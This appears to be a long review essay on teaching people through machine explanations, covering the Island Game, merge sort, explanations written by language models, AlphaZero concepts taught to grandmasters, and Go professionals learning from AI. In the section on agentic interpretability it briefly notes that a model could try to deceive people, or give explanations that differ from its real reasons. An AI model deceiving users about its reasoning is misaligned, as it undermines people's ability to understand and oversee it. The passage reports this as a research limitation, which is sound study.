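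A further problem with the first limit of the window is that the researchers estimated it from the same experiment they used to test it. They asked some participants to describe the strategy behind their moves. From what people wrote about three-move wins, they inferred a limit of two clauses for the online workers and four for the students, both below the seven clauses in the three-move rule. But people often can't put into words what they know how to do. Explanations helped with two-move wins, yet of 37 written answers about those wins from online workers who had received explanations, only two gave the complete rule. The researchers also asked about wrong and hesitant moves first, which would make people look less knowledgeable than they were.

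Even so, the estimates suggest that designers should aim for short rules. Ai and colleagues describe an earlier program for chess endgames that allowed seven clauses, give or take two, in a definition, to match the usual estimate of how many items people can hold in immediate memory. Seven clauses were apparently too many for a newcomer to the Island Game.

These results don't support the strong reading of the claim about superior minds. People can understand the three-move rule, since ordinary people learn to play noughts and crosses without mistakes, though usually not from nine training positions in a session of at most an hour. The explanation therefore failed to teach something that people can understand, and anyone who had seen only the three-move scores might have mistaken that failure for a limit of the human mind.

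### Teaching the parts first

One way to fit a long rule within the window is to teach it in parts. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tried this with merge sort, a standard method computers use to put a list in order.

Merge sort relies on a simpler operation, merging, which combines two sorted lists into one. The sorter compares the first item in each list, moves the smaller one to the result, and repeats. To sort 4, 6, 5, 2, 3, 1, the version in the experiment first merges neighbouring numbers, in turn, into the pairs 4 6, 2 5 and 1 3. It then merges the first two pairs into 2 4 5 6, and merges that with 1 3 to put all six numbers in order.

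Participants arranged pieces of fruit by weight. They could not see the weights, but they could put any two pieces on a balance to see which was heavier. Half learned merging before they practised sorting, and the other half practised sorting first. Within each half, one group received explanations of merging based on rules that a program had learned, and the other did not. All four groups had the same exercises. Scores on the final sorting test reflected how closely each participant's order matched the correct one.

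The researchers recruited 124 people and analysed the 79 whose scores on a reasoning test were near the average. People who had learned merging first sorted significantly better (p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on merging or sorting, and they did not increase the benefit of learning merging first.

According to the theory, order should matter because a program that already has the concept of merging can define sorting in three clauses instead of five. The earlier lesson increases the vocabulary from six concepts to eight, but the shorter rule still leaves the learner with a much smaller set of rules to search. In the researchers' simplified measure, the size of that set is 8³ = 512 with the concept of merging and 6⁵ = 7,776 without it.

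The difference could also simply be due to forgetting. Every group took the sorting test last. People who learned merging first went straight from sorting practice to the sorting test, while the others had the merging lesson in between and so had more time to forget. The researchers acknowledge that the position of a lesson could affect how well people recall it. They could have separated the two explanations by giving everyone the same delay between sorting practice and the test.

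The methods people used give some evidence that they relied on more than memory. The researchers compared each person's sequence of weighings with those that standard sorting programs would make. Among the 20 people who learned merging first without explanations, two used something like merge sort during practice and nine did so in the final test. Among the 20 who learned merging first with explanations, the number who used something like quicksort rose from seven to 13. Nobody had taught them quicksort, another efficient method, which splits a list around a chosen item and sorts each part separately. People with no background in programming seem to have worked out parts of these methods for themselves, though many did so inconsistently.

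This modestly supports the middle reading. A better order seems to have let people learn more from the same material, even though the lessons did not change anyone's working memory. It is less clear that order widens the window for explanations, because the explanations of merging had no measurable effect in either order. The theory had predicted this, since the explained way of merging took no less mental effort than the obvious one. A more direct test would be to teach pairs, then the two-move rule, then the three-move rule in the Island Game, and see whether the harm disappeared.

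### Explanations written by language models

In both experiments, people had written the templates that turned a program's rules into English. Writing templates takes expert effort for every new subject, but language models could translate the rules automatically. The 2025 study *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* tested whether people would learn from explanations produced this way.

Each electrical circuit had exactly one broken gate, and participants had to choose the best first test for finding it. A good test splits the possible faults into two equal groups, so that either result rules out half of them. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four yields one bit of information, while a test that splits them one and seven yields about 0.54 bits. The same strategy works for finding a blockage in water pipes or a number in an ordered list, and participants' final test included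 both of these problems as well as circuits.

A chain of programs produced the explanations. Hopper, a logic-learning program, first learned the strategy. Two coding models, Qwen2.5 Coder 14B and StarCoder2 15B, described Hopper's rules in English, and either DeepSeek R1 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet combined the descriptions into an explanation. DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini then scored the results. The researchers read the top-scoring quarter and chose one explanation for each of three lessons, putting technical correctness ahead of the score.

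The analysis covered 144 people. Forty studied without explanations, 62 received the language models' explanations, and 42 received short explanations by human experts. In the main analysis, the three groups did not differ significantly on circuits (p = 0.32), water pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41).

A difference appeared only when the researchers divided people by how well they did on their first problem. Among the 56 who did better on that problem, those with expert explanations outperformed on circuits both those who studied alone (p = 0.046) and those with the models' explanations (p = 0.038). The models' explanations gave them no detectable advantage over studying alone. These results justify another experiment but aren't firm, because the analysis was exploratory, the three groups averaged fewer than 20 of these people each, and one problem is a poor measure of ability.

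The expert's explanations look very different from the models'. For the lesson on choosing a test, the expert wrote three sentences, 38 words in all, telling the reader to note the sizes of the two groups that each test would produce and to pick the test whose smaller group is largest. The models' version takes more than 300 words to give the same rule. The reader first has to learn four new names, "Test Point Evaluator", "Circuit Divider", "Group Size Calculator" and "Optimal Test Finder", and what each one does, and then gets five numbered steps for using them.

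The AI judges scored the chain's explanations higher than those a single model wrote directly, and higher than the hand-made explanations from the Island Game and sorting experiments, including the one that had helped people find two-move wins. The judges scored qualities such as depth, creativity and level of detail, which favour a longer text, and their instructions did not require them to check whether a reader could hold it all in mind.

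They also missed errors. One explanation from DeepSeek R1 gave a method that does not work for circuits in general, because it assumes the gates lie along a single path. DeepSeek R1 gave it a score of 8, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave it 6, and o3-mini gave it 9. A developer who used such scores to improve an AI teacher could end up with explanations that look more and more thorough without teaching people any more.

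### Studies from 2026

The language models in the circuit experiment are now old, and current ones may write better explanations, especially if asked to be brief. The 2026 research does not repeat the experiment with newer models, but some of it is relevant to the same questions.

*Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) examined what students wrote after an AI tutor responded to their confusion. Longer responses were associated with less understanding and more renewed confusion, while concrete elaboration was associated with more understanding, even after accounting for length. This fits the idea that an explanation can contain more than its reader can take in, but the researchers did not vary response length, so students with harder problems may simply have received longer answers.

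Explanations may also hinder people in ways other than overloading them with a rule too long to learn. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), 38 people worked on a task with an AI partner. Those who received no explanations of its behaviour did somewhat better, though the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.136). The groups reported similar mental effort. The paper suggests that explanations may have interrupted the coordination between partners.

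*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, involved 2,383 people and AI tutors based on newer models, including GPT-5.5 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Participants completed part of a practice GRE, the American graduate school admissions test, spent an hour with a tutor or watching unrelated videos, and then answered new questions without help. Those with an AI tutor improved by about six percentage points more than those who watched the videos.

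Ratings were again a poor guide to learning. Fifty-one expert human tutors compared lesson plans by the different models and clearly preferred some models to others, yet the study detected no difference in how much students learned from the 12 AI tutors (p = 0.755). These raters were people, so the mismatch in the circuit experiment may not be limited to AI judges. It could be hard for anyone to tell from a lesson plan how much a student will learn.

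Northcutt and colleagues' students read the tutor's explanations and also did practice problems, and the study had no comparison group of people who spent the hour on practice questions by themselves. So we can't tell how much of the six-point gain came from the explanations and how much from the practice, which means the gain is not an explanatory effect in the sense used for the Island Game.

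## Chess grandmasters taught by AlphaZero

Chess is a harder case than noughts and crosses, which people knew how to win long before a program learned the rules for it, because the best chess programs choose moves that no person can fully explain. One of them, DeepMind's AlphaZero, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched inside AlphaZero for ideas that human players lack, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. They published the work as a preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), and later in a journal as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). All four players found more of AlphaZero's moves after the lesson, but the study was small and had no control group.

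### Knowledge that only the machine has

Schut and colleagues describe the gap between people and machines with two overlapping sets, human knowledge (*H*) and machine knowledge (*M*). *M* − *H* is the machine knowledge that humans lack. The paper's best-known example is move 37, a surprising move that AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol.

A machine can beat people just by calculating more, even if it uses no ideas that are new to them. Schut and colleagues looked instead for ideas that people lack and for new ways of using ideas they already have.

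*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, an earlier study, found that many human chess concepts can be decoded from the activity of AlphaZero's network. A grandmaster, unlike a complete beginner, therefore already shares many concepts with AlphaZero.

The researchers compared AlphaZero's games with games between grandmasters to show that *M* − *H* is not empty. Each layer of the network turns a chess position into a long list of numbers, called activations. They counted the independent directions in which these numbers varied across thousands of positions. In one late layer, they found 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, a difference of about 5%. In another layer, they found 6,771 and 6,544.

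This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something human games do not. But the extra directions are not necessarily ideas, and they could come from strange positions that players can learn nothing useful from. The positions varied about equally in the two sets of games, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Finding and filtering the concepts

The search began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. One version was stronger by 75 Elo points, so it would be expected to score about 61% of the points in a match against the other. The difference between them must have arisen late in training, so it was probably complex.

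Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the line it chose with lines it rejected, and looked for a pattern of activity that was stronger all the way along the chosen line. A pattern is a list of weights, *v*, with one weight for each activation, *z*. Its strength in a position is:

score = *v*₁*z*₁ + *v*₂*z*₂ + … + *v*ₙ*z*ₙ

If a layer had only three activations, say 2, 5 and 1 after the chosen move and 2, 3 and 4 after the rejected one, weights of 0, 1 and 0 would score the chosen move 5 and the rejected one 3. The real layers have thousands of activations, and the researchers looked for the smallest weights that would still score the chosen move higher, which leaves most of the weights at zero. For plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, they looked for weights that gave the chosen line a lower score.

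Each list of weights was a candidate concept, and other positions that fitted the same pattern served as examples of it. Many candidates were useless because they described only a single position or an idea that people already had, so the researchers applied two filters.

The researchers first filtered the candidate concepts by whether they could be taught to a weaker AI. For each concept, they used an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on the best move in fewer than 20% of the concept's examples. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. It learned a concept faster from that concept's examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, it reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

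The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each remaining concept from the directions found in human games, and then from those found in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions always gave the closer match, which removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would survive the first filter and 17 or 18 would survive both. A concept that passed was less typical of human games than of AlphaZero's, but some human players may still have known it.

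The 97.6% figure doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond people. Much of what the first filter removed was probably not knowledge. The pupil was also a neural network of the same design as its teacher, so it may have learned some things that people can't and missed others that they can.

The filter limits what the human results can show. If grandmasters learn the concepts that passed it, some machine knowledge can reach people. But their scores are not evidence about the concepts that the filter removed, which is where one would expect to find any idea that people can't be taught. The study therefore could not refute the strong reading, which requires only that *some* of a superior mind's knowledge stays out of reach.

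### The lesson and the scores

The pupils were Vladimir Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Dommaraju Gukesh, all of whom have held world titles. Schut and colleagues did not reveal which player got which score. Each player studied three or four concepts, different from those the others studied, in three phases:

1. The player chose a move in four puzzles for each concept.
2. The player went through the same puzzles again, now with AlphaZero's move and the continuations it had calculated.
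3. The player chose moves in new puzzles for the same concepts.

The lesson had no explanation in words, and nobody told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. Chess coaches also teach with themed puzzle sets, so the format was familiar. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
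| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The researchers give no totals, but these figures add up to 13 of 52 puzzles solved before the lesson (25%) and 24 of 52 after it (46%). The journal version lists the fourth player's final score as 7 of 15, which would make the second total 24 of 51. The first player accounted for nearly half of the overall gain, while the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before.

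### One concept learned and one not

In one puzzle from the first phase, White has to decide where to put a bishop on move nine. The grandmaster chose 9.Be3, a natural move that develops the bishop and helps control the centre. AlphaZero played 9.Bg5 instead. If Black attacks the bishop by pushing a pawn to h6, the bishop retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen.

White seems to have wasted a move, but the black pawn now stands on h6 instead of h7, which weakens the shelter around Black's king. In one continuation, White can give up the queen, which players value at nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. White gets no immediate return and goes on developing pieces. This sacrifice leaves White better with the pawn on h6 but would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

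The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterward. It is unclear what the player learned. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king, which the grandmaster called "not natural". Schut and colleagues suggest that both puzzles exploit an opponent's weaknesses for long-term gain, but admit that the exact connection isn't obvious.

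*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess, questions whether the players were missing a concept. Strong players already know that provoking a weakness can be useful. They may see the idea and still reject the move because they overlook something several moves later, or because they find it hard to weigh one plan against another. If so, the players' limited capacity was part of the obstacle in the first phase, since AlphaZero calculates far more than a person can.

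The preprint also describes a concept that a player did not learn. In the first phase, the player found AlphaZero's move, the pawn push 33.g4. After the lesson, the player rejected AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle for the same concept, the pawn push 18.a4.

This was not the only time a player named AlphaZero's move and then chose a more familiar one. Schut and colleagues suggest overthinking as a cause. Habit could be another, which would mean the player was unwilling to use the idea. A player may also have had a sound reason to distrust the move. All of these players get the same score as if they had never seen the idea. But a grandmaster who lists several plausible moves will sometimes include AlphaZero's by luck, so naming a move is weaker evidence of understanding than choosing it.

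### How much the scores prove

The study had no control group, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the concepts. The players might have improved just by getting used to the puzzles. They might also have learned that AlphaZero's answer is usually surprising and started to look for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think it less likely with players who routinely search for hidden ideas.

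As a control, the researchers also trained the AI student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. If a second group of grandmasters had studied random positions in the same way, the difference between the groups would have shown what the concepts added. Without that group, the study can report only a change in the grandmasters' scores, not how much of it came from the concepts.

The players also got different puzzles before and after the lesson, because they could have remembered the answers to repeated ones. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two phases at random, but with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, one phase could easily have been harder than the other.

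Because players were marked by agreement with AlphaZero, they could get no credit for a different move that was nearly as good, or full credit for choosing AlphaZero's move for the wrong reason. The results would be more convincing if the players also won more games, but the three phases did not test that.

The researchers report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, but their results are too mixed to produce an error that small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Even if the changes were as similar as those counts allow, the standard error would be about 0.32. The gain would then be less than three standard errors above zero, rather than seven. Chance alone would still be an unlikely explanation, but much less unlikely than with the published error.

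The researchers wanted pupils at the edge of human chess knowledge, who were the most likely to be ready for AlphaZero's ideas. An ordinary club player might learn nothing from the same puzzles, or might need years of preparation first. The grandmasters also had limited time, and Schut and colleagues think more time could have led to deeper insights.

The four players probably learned something from AlphaZero, but it is unclear whether they learned the particular concepts the researchers had found. They may have learned only to consider moves they used to dismiss, but even that would mean a machine had changed how some of the best human players think.

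Other fields may be harder to teach. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) contrasts AlphaZero with AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists use AlphaFold's predictions but have not gained new intuitions from them about how proteins fold. The paper classes this knowledge as unlearnable. That goes too far, because there may be a better way to teach it that no one has tried.

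### A machine that teaches about itself

The grandmasters could not ask AlphaZero why it rejected their moves. Been Kim, who worked on the AlphaZero study, has since proposed more active teaching. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Kim, Hewitt and colleagues argue that language models should help people understand the models through conversation.

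In interpretability research, people usually open up a model and inspect it. In what Kim and colleagues call *agentic interpretability*, the model helps them. Over several turns of conversation, it estimates what the user knows and where they are confused, and uses that estimate to help them understand the model more accurately. It also offers explanations the user did not think to ask for.

The proposal draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn most from tasks slightly too hard to do alone but manageable with guidance. This idea is close to the cognitive window. Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower manoeuvres. It could then introduce a new concept under a label such as "super_chess_37", design puzzles for it and answer the player's questions.

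They also suggest testing the player by showing them a new position, asking whether the concept applies, and comparing their answer with the machine's. If the machine can't supply an answer, a tester could instead check whether the player's rating improves.

Kim and colleagues concede that the method depends on a cooperative model. If a model is trying to deceive people, they think direct inspection is safer. Even an honest model may be unable to explain itself. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that every conversation is different, which makes results hard to reproduce, and that the reasons a model fluently gives may not be the ones that produced its answer.

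Tests on people are slow and expensive, so Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for learners during development. But a stand-in may predict another model's behaviour correctly without using the explanation, a danger named in the title of a later paper, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability: LLM Simulators Can Bypass Explanations* (2026). The explanation would then get credit for teaching something it did not. The same problem could affect training. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes scoring a model's explanations by how well an outside judge can use them to predict what the model will do. If the judge could make the predictions without them, a high score would be little evidence of what a person would learn.

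### New words for machine concepts

A machine's concept may not have a name in any human language. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues gave a language model new words. They trained only the numbers that represent each new word, using examples of the behaviour it should stand for, and then asked the model what the word meant.

One new word meant a single-sentence answer. When the researchers asked Gemma, a small Google model, for synonyms, its list included "lack". This made no sense to them, but they replaced the new word with "lack" and asked Gemma for "a lack answer". Its answers shrank from an average of 43 sentences to 16. With the same word, the median answer from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, fell from 37 sentences to four.

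Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym. It belongs to *M* − *H*, what machines know and people don't, yet a person can learn it in a few seconds. Some of the other knowledge in *M* − *H* may be no deeper, and people may not know it simply because nobody has told them. Longer descriptions worked better than single words. On average, a model's own description of a new word produced 83% of the intended change in behaviour, compared with 39% for the best synonym. These tests measured how the descriptions affected models, not how well people understood them.

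### Chess programs that explain in words

By late 2026, researchers had built parts of the chess tutor that Kim and colleagues imagined. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) built QUEEN by joining a strong chess network to a small language model. QUEEN plays at about the level of a typical grandmaster and uses its own analysis of the positions that could follow to explain in English why it prefers its move to the alternatives. The researchers assessed the explanations by QUEEN's playing strength, its results on puzzles and ratings from language models, none of which shows whether a reader learns anything. QUEEN is also no stronger than the grandmasters in the AlphaZero study, so it may have little to teach them.

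In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) tried to explain the choices of Stockfish, an engine far stronger than any person. They asked language models for short statements that were true of positions after Stockfish's move and false after a weaker one. They then tested the statements on new positions, where many failed. For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the original positions correctly but had little to do with why one side was better.

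Their method, BinProp, has a model propose general chess ideas and keeps those more common in winning positions than in losing ones. It then picks the ideas that best fit the move in question. This raised the score of Claude Fable 5 from 3.1% to 29.6%, the best result of the eight models they tried. The measure is strict because it takes the lowest of three accuracy figures, but a rule that answered at random would average about 35%. Many of the ideas were familiar, such as having more material or keeping both bishops, so they translate the engine's choice into terms players already know.

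Fifteen titled players compared BinProp's explanations with ones that the same models gave when asked directly. They preferred BinProp's in 60% of 232 choices, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 71%, so the true rate could be 50%. The players only chose which explanation they found better, and did not then try to solve new positions without it.

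## Go players after AlphaGo

The chess grandmasters studied puzzles that researchers had chosen to teach particular ideas. Professional Go players had no such lessons after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. They could replay its games, but it gave no reasons for its moves, and the public could not run a program stronger than the best professionals until nearly a year later.

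In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Databases hold complete records of professional games going back decades, so researchers can compare how professionals played before and after AlphaGo, a stronger player, appeared.

### Move 37

AlphaGo's most famous move, in the second game, was a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally against an opponent's stone to press it toward the edge of the board. Players learn from childhood to play it on the third or fourth line, because playing it any higher lets the opponent take too much territory underneath.

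In Dharna, Lu and colleagues' *AI Finds A Way* (2026), David Silver, who was in Seoul with the DeepMind team, recalls that Go players thought one move was a mistake by the person placing AlphaGo's stones. His colleague Marc Lanctot was watching in London, where the office's commentator briefly stopped talking. The people in the room then spent an hour or two guessing at the plan behind the move.

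*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2022) reports that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000. Anyone who judged a move by whether strong players would choose it could reasonably guess that the operator had made a mistake. The commentators' preparation misled them here, although it had served them well in games between people.

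Silver says that players now consider the move reasonable and that it has become part of Go knowledge. But a move can become normal because players understand why it works, or because they have seen a stronger player use it.

### Seven decades of professional moves

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, scored 5,857,513 moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They looked at the first 60 moves of each game. For each position, KataGo, a program far stronger than any person, chose its own best move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the human's. The score is:

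decision quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move), in percentage points

If KataGo's move would give a 52% chance of winning and the human's 49%, the human's move scores 97.

The quality of Go players' moves changed little for 66 years and then rose after 2016 and 2017. After superhuman AI arrived, ordinary moves improved a player's chances of winning by about 0.6 percentage points more on average than before, after adjusting for differences between players and between stages of the game. This is a small gain per move, but each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so the gains add up to about 18 percentage points, though an equal improvement by the opponent would cancel them out.

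The researchers also looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence never seen in an earlier game. They subtracted its number from 60 to get a novelty score, so a game that left known paths at move 10 scores 50. After 2016, players began to leave known paths earlier. Their new moves also got better, as these figures from the study's main regression show. They are in percentage points, relative to ordinary moves before superhuman AI:

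| Kind of move | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | +0.60 |
| First new move of the game | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Before AlphaGo, professional Go players usually hurt their position when they broke with precedent. Afterward, their new moves were on average only slightly worse than ordinary ones.

New moves can directly account for very little of the improvement, although the paper's title suggests that novelty caused it. Only one move in each game counts as the first new one, so its extra gain of about 0.5 points adds less than 0.01 to the average over 60 moves. Leaving familiar sequences of moves may have helped players later in the game, but this regression doesn't measure that. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established whether AI improved play by increasing novelty.

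### AlphaGo's games and open programs

An earlier study by some of the same researchers suggests that professionals learned very little from AlphaGo's games. In *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, Shin, Kim and Kim (2021) analysed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. The gap between their moves and an AI's best moves barely narrowed in the 19 months after Lee's defeat. It narrowed markedly after October 2017, when the free program Leela Zero came out.

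AlphaGo's games showed only where it had placed its stones. Players discussed the possible reasons for its moves, but they could not check their guesses. Leela Zero displayed candidate moves, with the chance of winning and a predicted continuation for each. A player could enter the move he would have made, see how far his chances fell, and look at the reply that exploited it.

Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that people learn from an AI when they can see its reasoning as well as its actions. But "reasoning" overstates what Leela Zero showed, because it never stated a principle and players had to work out for themselves why one line was better than another. The program also gave players unlimited examples and feedback on their own games, and the study cannot separate the benefits of these from the benefit of seeing its analysis. Some players may also have needed those 19 months to absorb AlphaGo's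 ideas.

South Korean men must serve in the military for 18 to 24 months, and professionals who were serving had little access to the new programs. Their moves showed no lasting improvement, while other professionals' moves got better. This makes it less likely that professional play was improving for some unrelated reason. But soldiers also had less time to practise and could play in at most one tournament a month, so lack of AI was not their only disadvantage.

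*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) dates the change earlier, to February 2017, when an update gave an older program, Leela, methods like AlphaGo's. Both dates follow the release of a program that players could consult. Choi and colleagues also found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, which played far below professional level. Players apparently needed a program that could show them something they did not know, not just more practice against a computer.

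A program could now also put its reasons into words. Dharna and colleagues cite work by Ma and colleagues (2026) on models that justify their actions in English, and suggest that understanding a superhuman model's surprising moves could speed up human learning. Researchers could test this in Go by giving one group of professionals Leela Zero's usual display and another the same display with an explanation in English. They could then compare how well the two groups played in positions that neither had studied.

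### Who learned most

Choi and colleagues studied 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019, focusing on the first 30 moves. Before the February 2017 release, professionals' moves lowered their chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with the AI's best move. Afterward, this loss shrank by 0.756 points, or about 30%.

Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older players. When the researchers divided players into three age groups, the youngest gained most and the oldest least. Older players still improved, even in games against each other.

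Choi and colleagues suggest that older professionals trust algorithms less and are less used to new technology. If so, they were held back partly by reluctance to use AI, as people often suspect older scientists are by reluctance to accept new ideas. But nobody recorded how much each player used AI. Older players may have used it just as much but learned more slowly, or they may have had less time to study and more habits to unlearn.

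Differences between countries also give some support to willingness as an explanation. Players in China and South Korea improved significantly more than players in Japan, where AlphaGo had played no match and the public had searched for it far less. An expert told the researchers that Japanese players regard Go as an art, which may have slowed their adoption of AI. Exposure and attitude explain the gap better than capacity, since Japanese professionals are unlikely to have less of it than their neighbours.

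Weaker professionals gained somewhat more than stronger ones. The loss per move fell by up to 49% in the bottom two tenths of players and by up to 45% in the top tenth. Because all the players were professionals, these results provide little evidence about what a beginner could learn from Leela Zero.

An AI judged the moves, as in the chess study, so results against other people are a useful check. Younger players won 53.1% of their games against older ones in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5% from 2017 to 2019. Age could explain some of that increase, since the same young players were gaining experience while their older opponents may have been declining.

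A person can also recognise that a machine's idea works and still refuse to use it. Markus Zijlstra, an expert at the board game Diplomacy, told Dharna and colleagues about an AI called Diplodocus that got very good results by committing to one alliance from the start. He thinks experienced players, including himself, could improve their average results by copying it. He has adopted parts of its strategy but not the full opening, because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he might otherwise do well in.

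Go professionals had a strong reason to overcome such reluctance, because a player who rejected better moves would lose to rivals who accepted them. Ke Jie, then the world's top player, lost 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017. He responded that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (Gobet and Sala, 2019).

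### Memorised openings or new principles

Better moves could come from understanding or from memory. Players learn standard corner sequences for the opening, called *joseki*, and AI programs have produced many new ones. A professional could memorise these without knowing why they work.

Shin and colleagues tested the memory explanation in several ways:

- **Moves that differ from the AI's.** About 60% of human moves were not KataGo's first choice. These moves also improved after 2016, which copying KataGo's first choices cannot explain.
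- **Unfamiliar positions.** By move 21, 99% of games had left every known sequence. Moves 21 to 50 still improved.
- **Replies to a deviation.** When an opponent stopped following the AI's best line, the player could no longer continue a memorised sequence of best moves. Replies to these deviations improved too.

They conclude that memorisation can't be the whole explanation. That seems right, but memory could explain more of each test's results than it first appears. Players often studied with Leela Zero, whose first choice may differ from KataGo's, and the programs display several good moves that a player could remember, along with answers to likely deviations. A position can also be new as a whole but have a familiar corner, so a player could use a memorised joseki at move 30 of a game unlike any other.

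One of Choi and colleagues' results looks more like copying. After open programs were released, the share of moves matching the AI's first choice rose by 3.1 percentage points more among younger players than among older ones. For moves matching any of the AI's top three choices, the difference was only 2.5 points. Relative to older players, then, younger ones switched from the AI's second and third choices to its first. They may have memorised the answer, though a player with finer judgement would make the same switch.

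The later stages of the game are a harder test of understanding, because positions there vary too much to memorise. Shin, Kim and Kim found that professionals improved in their own first 50 moves, which takes a game to about move 100, well beyond most memorised openings. But they found no improvement in each player's moves 51 to 140. Choi and colleagues' figures also show a sharp decline in the advantage of younger players, which was 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves and 0.050 over the first 180. This implies an advantage of only about 0.02 points per move after move 30.

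If players had learned principles that apply throughout the game, their play in its second half should have improved more than it did. They may instead have learned principles that apply mainly to openings, such as which areas of the board are worth taking first. Later moves also depend more on calculating exact sequences, and a better grasp of strategy does not speed up calculation. The evidence therefore suggests that players gained some real understanding of the opening and early middle game, but also memorised a great deal.

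Professionals describe a similar mixture of imitation and understanding. Michelle Kim (2026) reports in *AI Is Rewiring How the World's Best Go Players Think* that players train to reproduce AI's moves even when they don't understand its thinking. Lee Sedol told Kim that copying moves from an answer key is no longer art. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, told 서울신문 (Seoul Shinmun, 2026) in *AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다* that leading players memorise most of the AI's preferred moves. He thinks those who digest the moves and make them their own get the best results.

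Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that over 37% of Shin Jin-seo's moves match AI's choice. This is weak evidence of imitation, because about 40% of all the opening moves in the seven-decade study matched KataGo's, and most of the players who made them never saw a strong program.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points. Early in the first game, which he lost, KataGo played a move he had never seen. He told 서울신문 (Seoul Shinmun) that the move had unsettled him because he believed nobody who falls behind an AI can recover.

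Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that in the second game he followed an AI joseki of more than 50 moves without an error, which settled a quarter of the board. He could have played that part from memory, but not what followed. He had planned to avoid fighting, but when a fight broke out in the centre, he chose to cut KataGo's large group in two with move 102. He won by 4.5 points.

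He won the third game by 11.5 points. He had noticed that KataGo always plays the move it calculates to be best, and so doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. He therefore concentrated on securing territory and avoided complications. He could not have found that plan in a list of AI moves. It shows that he understood his opponent, but it is weaker evidence that he understood Go in a new way.

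Park Jung-sang, a professional player and commentator, told The Korea Times in *Humans strike back* (2026) that without ten years of learning from AI, a human would have found even a three-stone handicap difficult. But Shin Jin-seo said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. He considers winning without a handicap impossible, even if all humanity made it a goal.

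As in chess, some of that gap comes from calculation rather than new ideas. KataGo can reportedly examine 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. A person examining one per second would need more than seven hours.

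## Mathematical proofs that AI found and people cannot yet follow

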